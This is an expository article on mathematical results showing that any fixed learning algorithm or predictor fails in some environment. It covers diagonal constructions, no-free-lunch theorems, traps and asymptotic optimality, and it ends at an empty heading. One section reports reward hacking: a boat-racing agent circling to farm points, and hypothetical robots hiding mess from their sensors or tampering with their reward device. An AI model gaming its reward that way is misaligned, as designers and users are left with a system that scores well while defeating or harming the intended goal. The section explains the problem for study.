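# Environments that defeat any fixed learner, and what they mean for learning from reward

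## Learners, environments and reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn to act by trial and error. The program acts, something outside it responds, and a number, the reward, scores the result. Over many rounds the program shifts towards actions that bring more reward.

For any learning algorithm fixed in advance, someone can construct an environment in which it does badly. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this result. Designers also seldom manage to define a reward that measures exactly what they want, and a program trained on an approximation can score well while failing at the job.

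### Agents, environments and policies

In the standard model, the agent takes an action at each time step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and packets sent over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks for a predefined goal.

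The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives, for every possible history, an action or a probability for each action. An environment is a rule that gives, for every possible history and next action, a probability for each observation and reward that might follow. These probabilities can depend on any part of the history, however old, and the same action may have quite different results at different times.

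Most practical work makes the stronger assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and reward for each state and action. The agent sees the state, which contains everything in the history that is relevant to what comes next. Leike notes that most Atari video games fit this description if one combines the last four frames of the screen into a single observation. The smallest case, called a multi-armed bandit after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, has only one state, so the reward depends only on the latest action and luck. One can also turn any environment into a Markov decision process by treating each whole history as a state, but then no state ever recurs, and the usual algorithms rely on visiting each state many times.

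The return is the total reward that an agent collects. Over an endless run this total may be infinite, so theorists either take the average reward per step or discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ for some γ below 1. With γ at 0.99, the first 459 steps account for 99% of the total weight. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected return there.

For any environment with bounded rewards and finitely many actions and observations, some policy attains the highest possible discounted value, and finding it is a matter of computation if the environment is known. Ryabko and Hutter (2008) remark in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* that it is "far less clear" what an optimal agent would be if the environment is unknown. Their objective is a single policy that has high value in many environments at once.

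### Why a learning algorithm is a single policy

A learner that changes its policy as it goes is itself a policy, provided that a policy may depend on the whole history. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) split a learner into a set of simpler policies and a learning rule σ that picks one of them for each history. The set might contain every possible setting of the weights in a neural network, and the rule might be gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of experience. Given a history h, the rule picks the policy σ(h), and applying that policy to h yields the action probabilities σ(h)(h). The combination maps histories to action probabilities, as a policy does, so Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. The definition of a training algorithm in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization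 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the same condition, that what the algorithm does at each step may depend only on the transitions it has observed so far.

A fixed learner is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history and is chosen before anyone knows the environment. The rule never changes, but the learner's behaviour can change with experience. For example, the rule might be to try each of two actions 100 times, then stick with whichever gave more reward. Even in a Markov decision process, a fixed learner may respond differently to the same state on the first visit and on the thousandth.

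The equivalence matters because anyone who has the learner's code can work out what it would do after any history before that history happens, or the probability of each action if the learner is randomised. The proofs of defeat rely on this, so they do not cover cases where engineers halt a training run and rewrite the algorithm, unless the engineers are counted as part of the learner.

### Three ways to do badly

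The simplest way for a learner to fail is to get every prediction wrong. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers programs that read the start of a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A program learns the sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg proves that every computable predictor guesses every digit wrong on some computable sequence. This setting involves no actions or rewards.

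A learner can also receive less reward than was attainable. To measure this shortfall, we compare the value of what the learner goes on to do with the best value attainable from the same point in the same environment. Accurate prediction does not prevent it. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another, which the learner never tries, always gives 1. The learner can predict every reward it receives without error while collecting half of what it could have, because it gets no evidence about the action it does not take.

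The third measure, regret, looks back over the whole run and adds up the reward that the learner missed compared with the best alternative in some stated comparison class. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains why the raw total won't do: some problems simply offer more reward than others, so a high total may reflect an easy problem. For a bandit the natural comparison is with always playing the best action. For general environments, Leike compares the learner with the best policy for that environment over the same number of steps. (If the environment reacts to the learner, one has to ask what it would have done in response to different behaviour, which is the subject of a stricter measure, policy regret.)

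Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Over 1,000 rounds, always playing A yields 600 on average. A program that alternates between A and B forever yields 550, so its regret is 50. After 10,000 rounds, its regret is 500. This is called linear regret because it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, with the average loss per round staying at 0.05.

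The rule that tries each action 100 times and then commits incurs a regret of 10 during the trials. In about one run in thirteen, B looks better by chance, and the rule then loses 0.1 per round for ever. Its average regret after 10,000 rounds is around 85, which is far below 500 but still grows linearly in the long run. One remedy that Slivkins analyses is to keep alternating until the evidence shows with high confidence which action is worse, however long that takes, and then drop it. Regret then grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

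No algorithm can do much better than that on every problem. Telling apart two actions whose average rewards differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tries. With 10,000 rounds and a difference of 0.01, the whole run is barely enough, and a learner that splits its rounds evenly between the actions in the meantime has a regret of about 50. With a million rounds and a difference of 0.001, its regret is about 500, so a hundred times as many rounds produce only ten times as much regret. Every bandit algorithm is defeated in this mild sense on some problem, but this is compatible with learning. Theorists usually count a class of environments as learnable if some algorithm guarantees regret that grows more slowly than time in all of them.

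A learner can do well on one of these measures and fail on another. Leike describes a bandit in which one action always gives reward 0 and the other always gives reward 1, with a learner that takes the bad action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a million steps it does so 20 times, so its regret is 20, which is negligible. Yet at each of those steps its discounted value is at least 1 − γ below the best (on a scale from 0 to 1). Because these steps recur forever, the learner never reaches a point after which it is near-optimal at every step.

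The opposite case involves a trap, where the learner can never recover the future reward it has lost. In another of Leike's examples, which goes back to Marcus Hutter, the first action leads either to "heaven", with reward 1 for ever, or to "hell", with reward 0 for ever. A learner in hell can predict every reward correctly, and no action could earn it more than 0, but its regret still grows by 1 at every step.

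### The order of the quantifiers

The heaven-and-hell example has two worlds. In the first, action α leads to hell and β leads to heaven. In the second, the outcomes are swapped. A learner that takes α first has regret m after m steps in the first world and none in the second, and the reverse holds for a learner that takes β first. Every learner therefore does badly in one of the two worlds, but neither world is bad for every learner.

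Nearly all the results about defeated learners have the form "for every learner there is a bad environment", which is much weaker than "there is an environment that is bad for every learner". Legg proves two lemmas that show the difference. The first is that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The second is that every computable sequence has a predictor that gets it right at every step, namely a program that ignores the evidence and just generates that sequence, so no computable sequence defeats all predictors.

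If regret is measured against the best policy, the stronger statement cannot be true. A learner is a policy, so the best policy for a given environment over a given number of steps is itself one of the learners, and its regret there is zero. The weaker statement still matters because one has to choose the learner before the environment is set, without knowing which policy will be best.

Even if every learner does badly in some environment, a given learner may not do badly in the one it will face. The bandit bound is typical. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that for any algorithm, some environment gives it regret of at least the order of √(AT), with A actions and T steps. Slivkins adds that the algorithm could still have low regret on many or most other problems. These proofs construct the environment after the learner is fixed, using full knowledge of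 its algorithm. Most environments don't arise that way, although an opponent who has studied a system has a similar advantage.

An intermediate statement between these two is that there is a random choice of environment on which every learner does badly on average. For example, if a fair coin toss decides between the two heaven-and-hell worlds, every learner has an expected regret of m/2. This is a stronger result because the coin can be tossed without knowing the learner. However, a random choice doesn't always give a useful bound. If each learner fails on only one environment in a million, choosing uniformly among them may give an average regret only a millionth as large, as a remark by Slivkins implies. A good test of any theorem in this area is therefore what share of the environments it shows to be bad for a given learner.

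### When the reward is only an approximation

The discussion so far has taken the reward as given, and Leike explicitly sets aside where it comes from. In applied work, designers have to choose it. The true reward is a function that scores outcomes as the designers would after full consideration. They can rarely write this function out, so they train on a proxy reward that approximates it. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in ways that fail or harm the intended goal.

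OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an early case that has often been retold. The company was using a boat-racing video game, CoastRunners, in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms. Most players think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and trained an agent on the score.

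The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

On any of the measures above, it would be strange to call this agent a defeated learner. It had learned something about its environment that the designers had overlooked. DeepMind (2020) blamed the reward, arguing that the points for targets acted as a shaping reward (an extra reward along the way, meant to make a task easier to learn) and changed the optimal policy from racing to going in circles. A weaker learner that never found the lagoon might well have finished more races.

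*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argued against treating cases like this one as unrelated slips by individual designers. A formal reward is an attempt to capture an informal intention, and the attempt can go wrong for several general reasons. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, because the reward depends on what the robot perceives and not on the state of the office. If its designers reward the use of bleach because it usually accompanies cleaning, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Some device also has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could tamper with that device. The paper expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grow more complex. Later work formally defined when raising the score on one reward function can lower it on another.

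The two difficulties seem to meet in that expectation. The theorems about learners hold the reward fixed and concern environments that the learner can't handle. In the boat race, the agent handled the environment well, but the reward was at fault. In both cases, somebody chooses a learner or a reward in advance, and a sufficiently rich environment contains a situation for which that choice is wrong. The difficulty of learning an environment and the difficulty of choosing a reward for it may have a shared mathematical cause, or they may only resemble each other.

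## Proofs that every predictor fails on some simple sequence

The oldest proofs that every fixed learner can be defeated concern a learner that only predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Its guesses don't change what follows, so it can't fall into a trap or provoke an opponent, and it just has to find the pattern.

### Putnam's argument and the avoider games

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to construct an inductive logic, a formal method for measuring how strongly past observations support a prediction. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no such method could be universal. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) restates the argument as a conflict between two requirements. The method should eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning every sequence some program can generate. It should also be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could use it.

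Putnam's proof was rather involved, but Sterkenburg gives one that takes a few lines. Suppose a computable method gives a probability for each possible next digit. We can build a sequence by running the method on the digits so far, starting with none, and each time adding a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence has a computable pattern. But the method never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. Building an environment by running the learner and doing the opposite of what it predicts is called a diagonal construction.

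Other people reached the same idea through games. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) traces these games back to Michael Scriven, who imagined a predictor playing against an avoider who works out the prediction and then does something else. Scriven concluded that human beings are inherently unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson rejected this with an argument that relies, without naming it, on the halting problem, which is that no program can tell for every program whether it will ever finish. If the predictor is computing what the avoider will do while the avoider is computing the prediction, both calculations may run forever. David Dowe and Ray Solomonoff later independently restated the contest in terms of computer programs.

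Brand and Dowe treat prediction as a repeated game of matching pennies. In each round both players produce a 0 or a 1. The copier wins if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. If both must use programs that always finish, whoever chooses second has the advantage. A copier who knows the evader's program can run it and give the same digits. Even if the evader picks a program at random, the copier can store a long list of likely candidates and move on to the next one after each error. An evader who chooses second can use the same methods and flip the digits. The game therefore has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither player would want to abandon.

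The symmetry disappears if programs may run for ever and an unfinished run counts as a 0. After d errors, the copier runs program number d from a list of all programs. If the evader is using program number x, the copier makes at most x errors and matches it from then on. The evader can't use the same strategy with the answers flipped, because it would have to answer 1 whenever the copier's program runs for ever, and it can't always detect that. The copier wins only in theory, though, because nobody can wait for an endless run to finish before counting it as a 0.

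### Legg's construction, step by step

In 2006 Legg removed the second player and asked how complicated a sequence must be to defeat a predictor. His construction starts with a predictor p that halts with a guess on every finite string of digits.

1. Run p on the empty string and let the first digit be the opposite of its guess: x₁ = 1 − p(empty string).
2. Run p on x₁ and let x₂ = 1 − p(x₁).
3. Run p on x₁x₂ and let x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂). Continue in the same way for ever.

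Because p always halts, every step finishes, and a program q that follows these instructions produces an infinite sequence. Each digit is the opposite of p's prediction, so p is wrong every time. The program q consists of a copy of p and a few fixed instructions for running it and flipping the result. It is therefore longer than p by at most a constant c, which is the same for every predictor, so a short predictor fails on a sequence that has a short description.

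One predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. A sequence defeats it if each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. At the start there is a tie, so the predictor guesses 0 and the first digit is 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1 and the second digit is 0, which restores the tie. The same two steps then repeat, giving 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though the sequence follows a simple alternating rule.

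*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) notes, however, that on tosses of a biased coin this predictor attains the lowest possible error rate in the long run without knowing the bias. If the coin lands on 1 in 70% of tosses, the predictor errs on 30%, and no other computable predictor does better.

One could repair the predictor so that, whenever there are at least two digits and they have alternated from the start, it predicts that the alternation will continue, and otherwise it predicts the majority digit. The construction then yields 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which alternates from the fifth digit onwards, and the repaired predictor gets every digit wrong. Each further repair produces a new predictor, which has its own bad sequence.

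To turn this into a problem about reward, suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one, and the digits alternate. The majority predictor gets no reward, and its regret against the policy "alternate" grows by 1 at every step, even though the environment contains no trap and doesn't react. Legg points out that a reinforcement learner has to predict reward to choose its actions, so the limits on computable predictors apply to computable reinforcement learners too.

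### How complex a good predictor has to be

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A million alternating digits have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. The same constants appear in the results below.

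A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, the predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however long and complex its opening. This leaves open whether a simple predictor could learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity n.

Legg first shows that a predictor of complexity about n can do it. The obvious approach is to run all programs of up to n bits and see which of them reproduce the digits so far. But some programs stop producing output without warning, and the predictor can't tell whether to keep waiting for them. Legg's solution is to build in one number, h, which counts the programs of up to n bits that produce infinite sequences. To predict digit k+1, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have produced k+1 digits, then follows one that agrees with the digits so far. For large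 enough k, only the h genuine programs get that far, and the observed digits have ruled out every sequence but the right one. From then on all the guesses are correct. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, so writing down h takes about n bits, plus a few more that grow with the logarithm of n. (The proof establishes that h exists but gives no way to compute it.)

A predictor can't learn every sequence of complexity up to n if its own complexity is much less than n. Suppose p does learn all of them. The diagonal construction gives a sequence of complexity at most K(p) + c on which p fails. Since p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, so K(p) is greater than n − c.

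Some individual sequences of complexity about n also defeat every predictor of complexity much less than n. Legg proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose kth digit some program can produce within 2ᵏ steps, for all large k. It does so by trying more and more programs and running them for longer and longer. The sequences that force a predictor to be complex therefore take more than exponential time to compute, and it is hard to see how one would turn up in practice. The sequence that defeats an ordinary predictor takes far less computation, because each digit requires only one run of that predictor.

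Very powerful predictors are also hard to find mathematically. Any consistent formal system that can express the claim contains no proof, once n is large enough, that a particular program learns all sequences up to complexity n. Legg estimates that this limit on n is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and output the predictor it was about. That predictor would then have a short description, which the previous theorem rules out.

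### What a randomised predictor gains

A randomised predictor chooses a probability for each digit and draws its guess accordingly. This can prevent complete failure, because guessing by fair coin toss is right half the time on average on every sequence, even one written by somebody who knows the program.

The diagonal construction still prevents a computable probabilistic predictor from averaging fewer errors than one half on every computable sequence. The construction estimates the probability that the predictor will guess 1 for the next digit, then makes that digit whichever value the predictor is less likely to guess. Leshem proves that for every computable probabilistic predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it makes at least N/3 errors on average in N rounds, while another computable predictor makes none. The bound is N/3 because the proof estimates each probability only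 to within 1/6. Finer estimates bring the bound as close to N/2 as one likes.

Randomising therefore cuts the worst-case error rate from 100% to about 50%, but regret still grows linearly. When the predictor is compared only with a fixed list of rivals, randomising can keep regret growing more slowly than time. The benefit depends on nobody knowing the random draws in advance. A predictor that uses a pseudorandom generator with a known seed is deterministic, so it can still be wrong every time.

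### More powerful predictors

Putnam's two requirements conflict, but one can give up computability and keep the other. One way is to average the probabilities given by all computable predictors, with positive initial weights that sum to at most 1, and shift weight towards those that predict well. Sterkenburg measures the result by log loss, which is −log₂ q when the predictor gave probability q to the digit that came. On a sequence of any length, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor with initial weight w by at most log₂(1/w). If a predictor starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture never falls more than about 10 bits behind it. The mixture learns every computable sequence.

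No program can list exactly those predictors that always halt, so nobody can compute this mixture. Solomonoff's version, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, mixes over all programs, including those that stop producing output. A program can list these, and can approximate from below the probability that the mixture assigns to any string. But Sterkenburg shows by a second diagonal argument that the mixture's predictions can't be approximated from below. A program can compute a series of approximations that converges to each prediction, but a later approximation is not guaranteed to be better than an earlier one. The user has to stop at some point, and if a program decides when, the result is a computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence.

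Even Solomonoff's mixture, an incomputable ideal predictor, can fail to learn a simple pattern if the rest of the sequence is incomputable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider an agent that uses the mixture to predict the whole record of its own actions and the environment's responses. Each response copies the action before it. Adapting a theorem from 2011, they prove that for some series of actions the mixture never assigns reliably high probability to the correct response. These actions have to be incomputable, because otherwise the whole record would be computable and the mixture would learn it. An adversary that runs on a computer therefore can't cause this failure, and Wyeth and Hutter add that the agent might never choose such actions.

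A small correction also removes the failure. In Solomonoff's mixture, the probabilities of the next digit can add up to less than 1, to allow for programs that stop. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the mixture learn any deterministic environment of this computable kind, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

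Leshem's July 2026 paper keeps the predictor computable but requires it to match only a restricted class of predictors, the primitive-recursive ones. These are roughly the programs in which the number of times each loop can repeat is known before the loop starts. They always halt, and a program can list them. The class is large enough to include every predictor with a fixed, finite memory, as well as programs that would take longer than any feasible time to run.

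Leshem constructs a computable "superpredictor" that averages more and more of them. Predictor number e joins at round e(e+1)/2, with a weight that depends on past errors. On every sequence, the expected number of errors after N rounds exceeds that of predictor number e by at most

e(e+1)/2 + √N × [ln((e+1)(e+2)) + 0.43].

For predictor number 100, this bound is about 6,000 after 10,000 rounds, which guarantees little. After a million rounds it is about 14,700, or 1.5% of the rounds. The theorem holds wherever the sequence comes from. But if one lists programs by length, a program of 100 bits might have a number near 2¹⁰⁰ and join only after about 2¹⁹⁹ rounds.

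The superpredictor cannot itself be primitive recursive. If it were, the diagonal construction would produce a primitive-recursive sequence on which it erred at least a quarter of the time, while some member of the class made no errors. Leshem also builds a single computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive predictor errs half the time in the long run, while the error rate of one version of the superpredictor tends to zero. This version relies on tables of the sequence's opening digits, which Leshem adds to the list of predictors. Each table stops helping when its digits run out, but the mixture can then switch to a longer one. The theorem proves that a mixture can beat every member of the class it mixes, but it gives no reason to think that a mixture would learn to predict this sequence without the tables.

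### The no-free-lunch theorems

The diagonal construction gives each deterministic predictor a sequence on which every guess is wrong, but such sequences are rare. Any deterministic predictor has a different record of right and wrong guesses on each of the 2ᴺ binary sequences of length N, because where two sequences first differ, it makes the same guess on both and is right on only one. Every possible record therefore occurs exactly once. Of the 1,048,576 sequences of 20 digits, one makes the predictor wrong on every digit, one makes it right on every digit, and the average is 10 errors. With 1,000 digits, fewer than one sequence in a billion produces an error rate of 60% or more.

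No-free-lunch theorems extend this kind of counting to other tasks. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers the search for a high or low value of an unknown function with finitely many inputs and outputs. A search algorithm repeatedly chooses an input it hasn't tried and observes its value. The paper proves that, averaged over all possible functions, every algorithm is equally likely to produce any given series of values. Any measure of performance that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for every algorithm. For example, an algorithm that moves toward lower values does as well on average at finding a maximum as one that moves toward higher values.

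The table lists all eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to three inputs. Two of the columns concern a learner that has seen f(1) and f(2) and must guess f(3). The last two concern a search for an input with the value 1, starting from either end.

| f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | Guess that f(3) equals f(2) | Guess that f(3) differs from f(2) | Looks to find a 1, from the left | Looks to find a 1, from the right |
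|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | none exists | none exists |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | 1 | 1 |

Each guessing rule is right on four functions. Each search needs one look on four functions, two looks on two, and three looks on one. Which functions need how many looks depends on the search.

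*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the functions that fit a learner's data. If a function has n inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen its values at m inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. At any unseen input, an equal share of them gives each possible output. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and only one in 19 of them sends 0 to 0, the value most people would guess. For example, x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with the remainder taken after division by 19, fits the data but sends 0 to 9.

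The theorems leave out some things that matter in practice. They ignore computing time, and they count only inputs that the algorithm has not yet seen. (A no-free-lunch theorem also exists for corrupted rewards, with different assumptions.)

### Does a uniform average describe any real world?

The natural objection is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible functions. Nearly all functions on a large domain have no pattern, so learning from them is useless. Igel and Toussaint make this objection precise in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For a set of equally likely functions, all search algorithms perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among its inputs gives a function that is also in the set. They argue that the classes of problems that arise in practice are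 unlikely to have this property. In the table, the functions that never decrease are 000, 001, 011 and 111. This set is not closed, and a search that starts from the right finds a 1 on its first try whenever there is one.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that the real distribution of problems may be far from uniform, but argues that this alone does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution, and every algorithm again performs equally well when averaged over all possible distributions. For example, the search from the right does well on functions that never decrease but badly on functions that never increase.

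Wolpert compares two scientists who test learning methods on data held back from training. The first uses cross-validation, choosing the method that does best on those tests, while the second chooses the one that does worst. Averaged over all functions, the two predict new cases equally well. Wolpert admits that it is hard to produce functions on which the second scientist does better, and that hardly anyone would choose methods that way. But the preference for cross-validation depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

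Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone cannot supply the assumption, because learning which problems to expect is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it too. They illustrate this with a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day, a creature survives only if it returns the number it receives. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. If the original population contained all functions equally, only one survivor in 19 passes the fourth day's test on a new input, which is no better than chance. Selection improves performance on new inputs only if the original population favoured some functions over others.

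### The reply from simplicity, and its limits

Ebtekar and colleagues think the right starting point is a preference for functions and sequences with short programs. They argue that simple mechanisms would be more common than complicated ones in a real population, so creatures that survived three days would do much better than chance on the fourth. Solomonoff's mixture has this preference built in, since it gives a program of length L a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ.

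However, program length depends on the language. In a language with a one-letter command for the cubic function above, that function would be simpler than "return the input". Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any probability distribution can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. They therefore ask how accessible a predictor is to someone with a given stock of information and tools, rather than how simple it is in absolute terms. Their main theorem shows that, on any data, the log loss of a Solomonoff mixture with access to this stock exceeds a rival's by at most a constant plus the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the stock lacks. A rival can therefore predict much better than the mixture only if its code already contains some of that missing information.

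This is a strong guarantee, but it only compares the mixture with other predictors. On data without any pattern, the mixture does badly, and so does every other predictor. Wolpert makes a similar point about earlier attempts to refute the no-free-lunch theorems with Kolmogorov complexity. They assume a prior that favours short programs and then show that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with the theorems.

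The mixture is also incomputable. Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) combines this problem with the dependence on language. Defenders can say that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, but no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour, so the choice matters again if they rely on approximations. For an agent that acts, the effects of a bad choice can be permanent. The "dogmatic prior", for example, keeps an agent from ever exploring.

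Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal of Solomonoff's mixture gives much guidance on building real learners. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the mixture under some choice of language, and every approximation loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. Ebtekar and colleagues cite this result among the signs that modern networks may have a general bias towards short programs. Sterkenburg thinks the result identifies one particular bias, and that researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits. Sterkenburg's reading seems right, since the experiment measured simplicity with a standard compression method, which detects only some of the patterns that a short program can produce.

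A preference for simplicity also makes the diagonal construction more relevant. If all sequences of 1,000 digits are equally likely, the alternating sequence has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the majority predictor's failure on it hardly affects the average. Under Solomonoff's weights, the alternating sequence has probability at least 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of a program that generates it, perhaps a few dozen bits. By Legg's lemma, every short predictor also fails on a sequence with non-negligible probability, because a program only slightly longer than the predictor generates that sequence.

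## Proofs about environments with irreversible mistakes

An agent may be unable to recover from a mistake, because one action can decide all the reward that follows, whereas a predictor that gets one digit wrong still gets to guess the next. Environments with irreversible mistakes can defeat a learner without any diagonal construction, and they can be extremely simple.

### Two doors

The heaven-and-hell example can be pictured as two doors, one leading to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever. Once the agent goes through a door, it can't go back. The reward is behind the left door in the left world and behind the right door in the right world, and the agent can't tell beforehand which world it is in.

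A policy that opens the left door with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)m after m steps in the left world and pm in the right world. If p is 0.9, it loses a tenth of the available reward in the left world and nine tenths in the right, on average. The worst-case expected loss is smallest when p is one half, so every policy loses at least half of the available reward in expectation in one of the worlds. Waiting doesn't help, because it provides no evidence about which world the agent is in. If the doors didn't lock, an agent that opened the wrong one would receive 0, go to the other and lose only one step's reward.

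The two worlds have equally short descriptions, so a preference for simple environments doesn't favour either door. Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that traps therefore rule out regret that grows more slowly than time, even for a finite class of environments. In pure prediction, by contrast, a mixture over a finite class has a total log loss at most a fixed amount above that of its best member.

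### Asymptotic optimality

One response is to judge the agent without counting its past losses. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider only the gap between the agent's value and the best value attainable from its present position. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if this gap tends to zero in each of them, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over all steps so far tends to zero in each. The bandit learner that takes the bad action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal.

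Under both standards, an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal from then on, because it can no longer do any better. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, even with this allowance, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. This holds for every computable way of discounting the future.

The proof compares a plain environment with one that has a hidden prize. In the plain environment, the action "up" always gives reward 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. Always going up has value 0.5, while a policy about to go down 29 times in a row has value at most 0.37. A strongly optimal policy can make only finitely many such runs, so it makes none after some time T.

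The other environment is identical until T. After that, 29 downs in a row unlock a reward of 1, which continues for as long as the agent keeps going down. Going down for ever is then worth 0.99²⁸, or about 0.75. The policy's observations are the same as in the plain environment, so it acts the same way, and its value stays at least a quarter below the best for ever. This environment contains no trap, since the reward remains available, and the policy fails because it has stopped exploring.

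No computable deterministic policy can meet the weak standard either. The diagonal construction is enough to show this, using an environment that gives reward 1 for every action except the one the policy would choose. An incomputable policy can meet the weak standard under ordinary discounting by powers of γ. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that goes through a list of all computable environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step k, it also has probability 1/k of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k steps. The bursts have to get longer because a prize might require a run of any length.

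Even incomputable policies fail if the agent becomes more far-sighted with age. Suppose the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). At any step t, half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t, so it can be worth running a test that lasts as long as the agent's life so far. An agent that keeps repeating tests of that length forever spends too large a share of its time on them to meet even the weak standard.

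### What randomness changes

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter nevertheless constructed an agent that meets the strong standard, called Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). It succeeds in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, which is a larger class than the 2011 theorem covers.

The assumptions differ in three respects. Inq's policy is randomised, its gap needs to close only with probability 1, and its horizon has to be bounded, so Inq doesn't become more far-sighted over time. Neither the bounded horizon nor Inq's incomputability can explain the different result, because the 2011 proof already covers ordinary discounting and incomputable policies. The randomness explains it, because a randomised policy can explore with a probability that tends to zero and still explore infinitely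 often, so there is no time T after which a hidden prize is certain to stay undiscovered.

Choosing at random when to begin a long run would not be enough, because the agent would then be committed to actions that might give no reward, and its value would drop every time. Inq therefore decides at each step whether to continue the run, which the paper calls an expedition. This makes long expeditions rare. If an agent explored with a preset probability at each step t and had to complete infinitely many runs of 29 exploratory steps, that probability could fall no faster than roughly t^(−1/29). It would still be 0.62 after a million steps.

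Inq makes each expedition more likely the more information it expects to gain, up to a cap, rather than following a preset schedule. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its total probability of exploring tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can do the same. They also concede that an agent that kills itself on the first step, and receives 0 thereafter, satisfies the definition.

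### Exploring until something fatal happens

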